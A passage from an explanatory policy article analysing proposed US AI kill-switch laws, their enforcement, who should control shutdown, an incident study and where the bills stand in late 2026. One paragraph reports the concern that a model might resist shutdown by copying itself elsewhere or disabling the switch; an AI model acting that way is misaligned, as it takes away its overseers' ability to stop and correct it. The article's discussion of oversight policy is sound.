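| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | Allowed | Not mentioned | Appeals only |

### Will the switch work?

The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, but doesn't explicitly require them to test that ability. Federal officials must check that a company has complied after an order, but that is late to discover that the shutdown mechanism doesn't work. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This allows for honest mistakes, but gives companies little reason to look for defects. The annual rules could address this by requiring regular drills.

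The penalty for defying an emergency order is at most $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A model that earns more than that would still make money after the fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few large companies would openly defy a court. Still, a penalty based on revenue would better deter the companies with the most powerful models.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the further problem that a model may resist shutdown, for example by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. A legal duty can give a company a reason to keep the switch out of the model's reach, though it can't make a resisting model stop. The bill classifies interference with a shutdown as an incident, which the company must report within 15 days.

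### Who should control the switch?

Under the House bill, the government would order a shutdown and the company would carry it out. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he would let the companies decide whether to use it.

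AI companies know most about their systems and can act fastest, but a shutdown costs them revenue. A government doesn't have that conflict of interest, though it may know much less about the model and the services that depend on it. Officials may also fear blame for a disaster more than blame for an outage, which would lead to needless shutdowns.

Lieu's side can reply that the US government already stops AI systems without a law written for that purpose. In addition to the June export-control order, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to Perez. OpenAI complied under protest, and the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. A presidential order on frontier AI, signed shortly before the action against Anthropic, doesn't specify who may halt a system. The House bill would at least require Homeland Security to consult the commerce secretary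 and the director of national intelligence, and to report its reasons to Congress. But it sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require the department to publish its reasons.

Supporters also expect an economic benefit. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies with reliable controls will be able to use AI in riskier work and win customers. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut powerful systems down. The result doesn't show how much disruption voters would accept from a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that businesses could lose a model they rely on because of an incident elsewhere.

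Rand Paul, a Republican senator, objects that a broad mandate could cover ordinary AI throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He is right that a rule written for the most powerful models could suit a hospital poorly, but a hospital does need a way to stop an AI that starts recommending the wrong drugs. Making sure that patients still get the right drugs once the AI is stopped is harder, and a general mandate doesn't ensure that any more than having no mandate does.

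Some newer proposals are more specific. The AI INSIGHT Act, a House Republican bill, covers AI agents on federal civilian networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill's sponsor says it would let agencies see which agents they have, limit each one to the access its job requires, and shut it off if necessary. An agency could then stop one agent and leave the others working. The same controls would be useful in a hospital, regardless of how much the model cost to train.

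### What the incident data can support

Perez's incident study found no stop in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents, which offers some evidence about what a law should do. Two language models coded the incidents independently, under a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. Fixing the protocol prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the theory, and disagreements between the models can reveal ambiguous cases.

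Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence because both read the same account of each incident. If a journalist didn't mention that somebody switched the system off, both models would probably record that nobody had. Suppose accounts leave out a quarter of the stops that happened. The roughly 243 recorded stops would then represent 324 real ones, and the share of incidents without a stop would fall from 80 to 73 per cent. That is still a large majority, so the finding would hold.

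The 80 per cent also doesn't measure how much harm a stop would have prevented, since some incidents are over before anyone can intervene. The reasons the stops were missing are more useful to lawmakers. An official with the power to order a shutdown can't do much about an agent that nobody has the technical means to stop, so for agents the bill's duty to maintain a working switch may matter more than its emergency power. For informational and economic harms, stops were missing mostly for legal or institutional reasons. The bill may do little about these harms, because they would often fall well short of ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

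The data also can't show how often people stop AI systems needlessly, because those systems have usually harmed nobody and so won't appear in a database of AI harm. The study therefore supports a duty to be able to stop AI systems, but it can't help lawmakers decide how readily officials should use that ability.

### Where the bills stand

None of the US bills described here had become law by the end of November 2026. Kennedy tried to pass his quickly by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Paul's objection blocked the attempt without a vote on the bill. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

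The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which gives him more influence over what the House considers next.

A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because it covers development, it could apply to a dangerous model that a company hasn't released, which Lieu's bill probably can't. It could also allow action before an incident.

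The two sides disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the revised text hasn't been published.

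Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain because the White House remains Republican. States may move faster than Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If Lieu's bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, he will have to reintroduce it.
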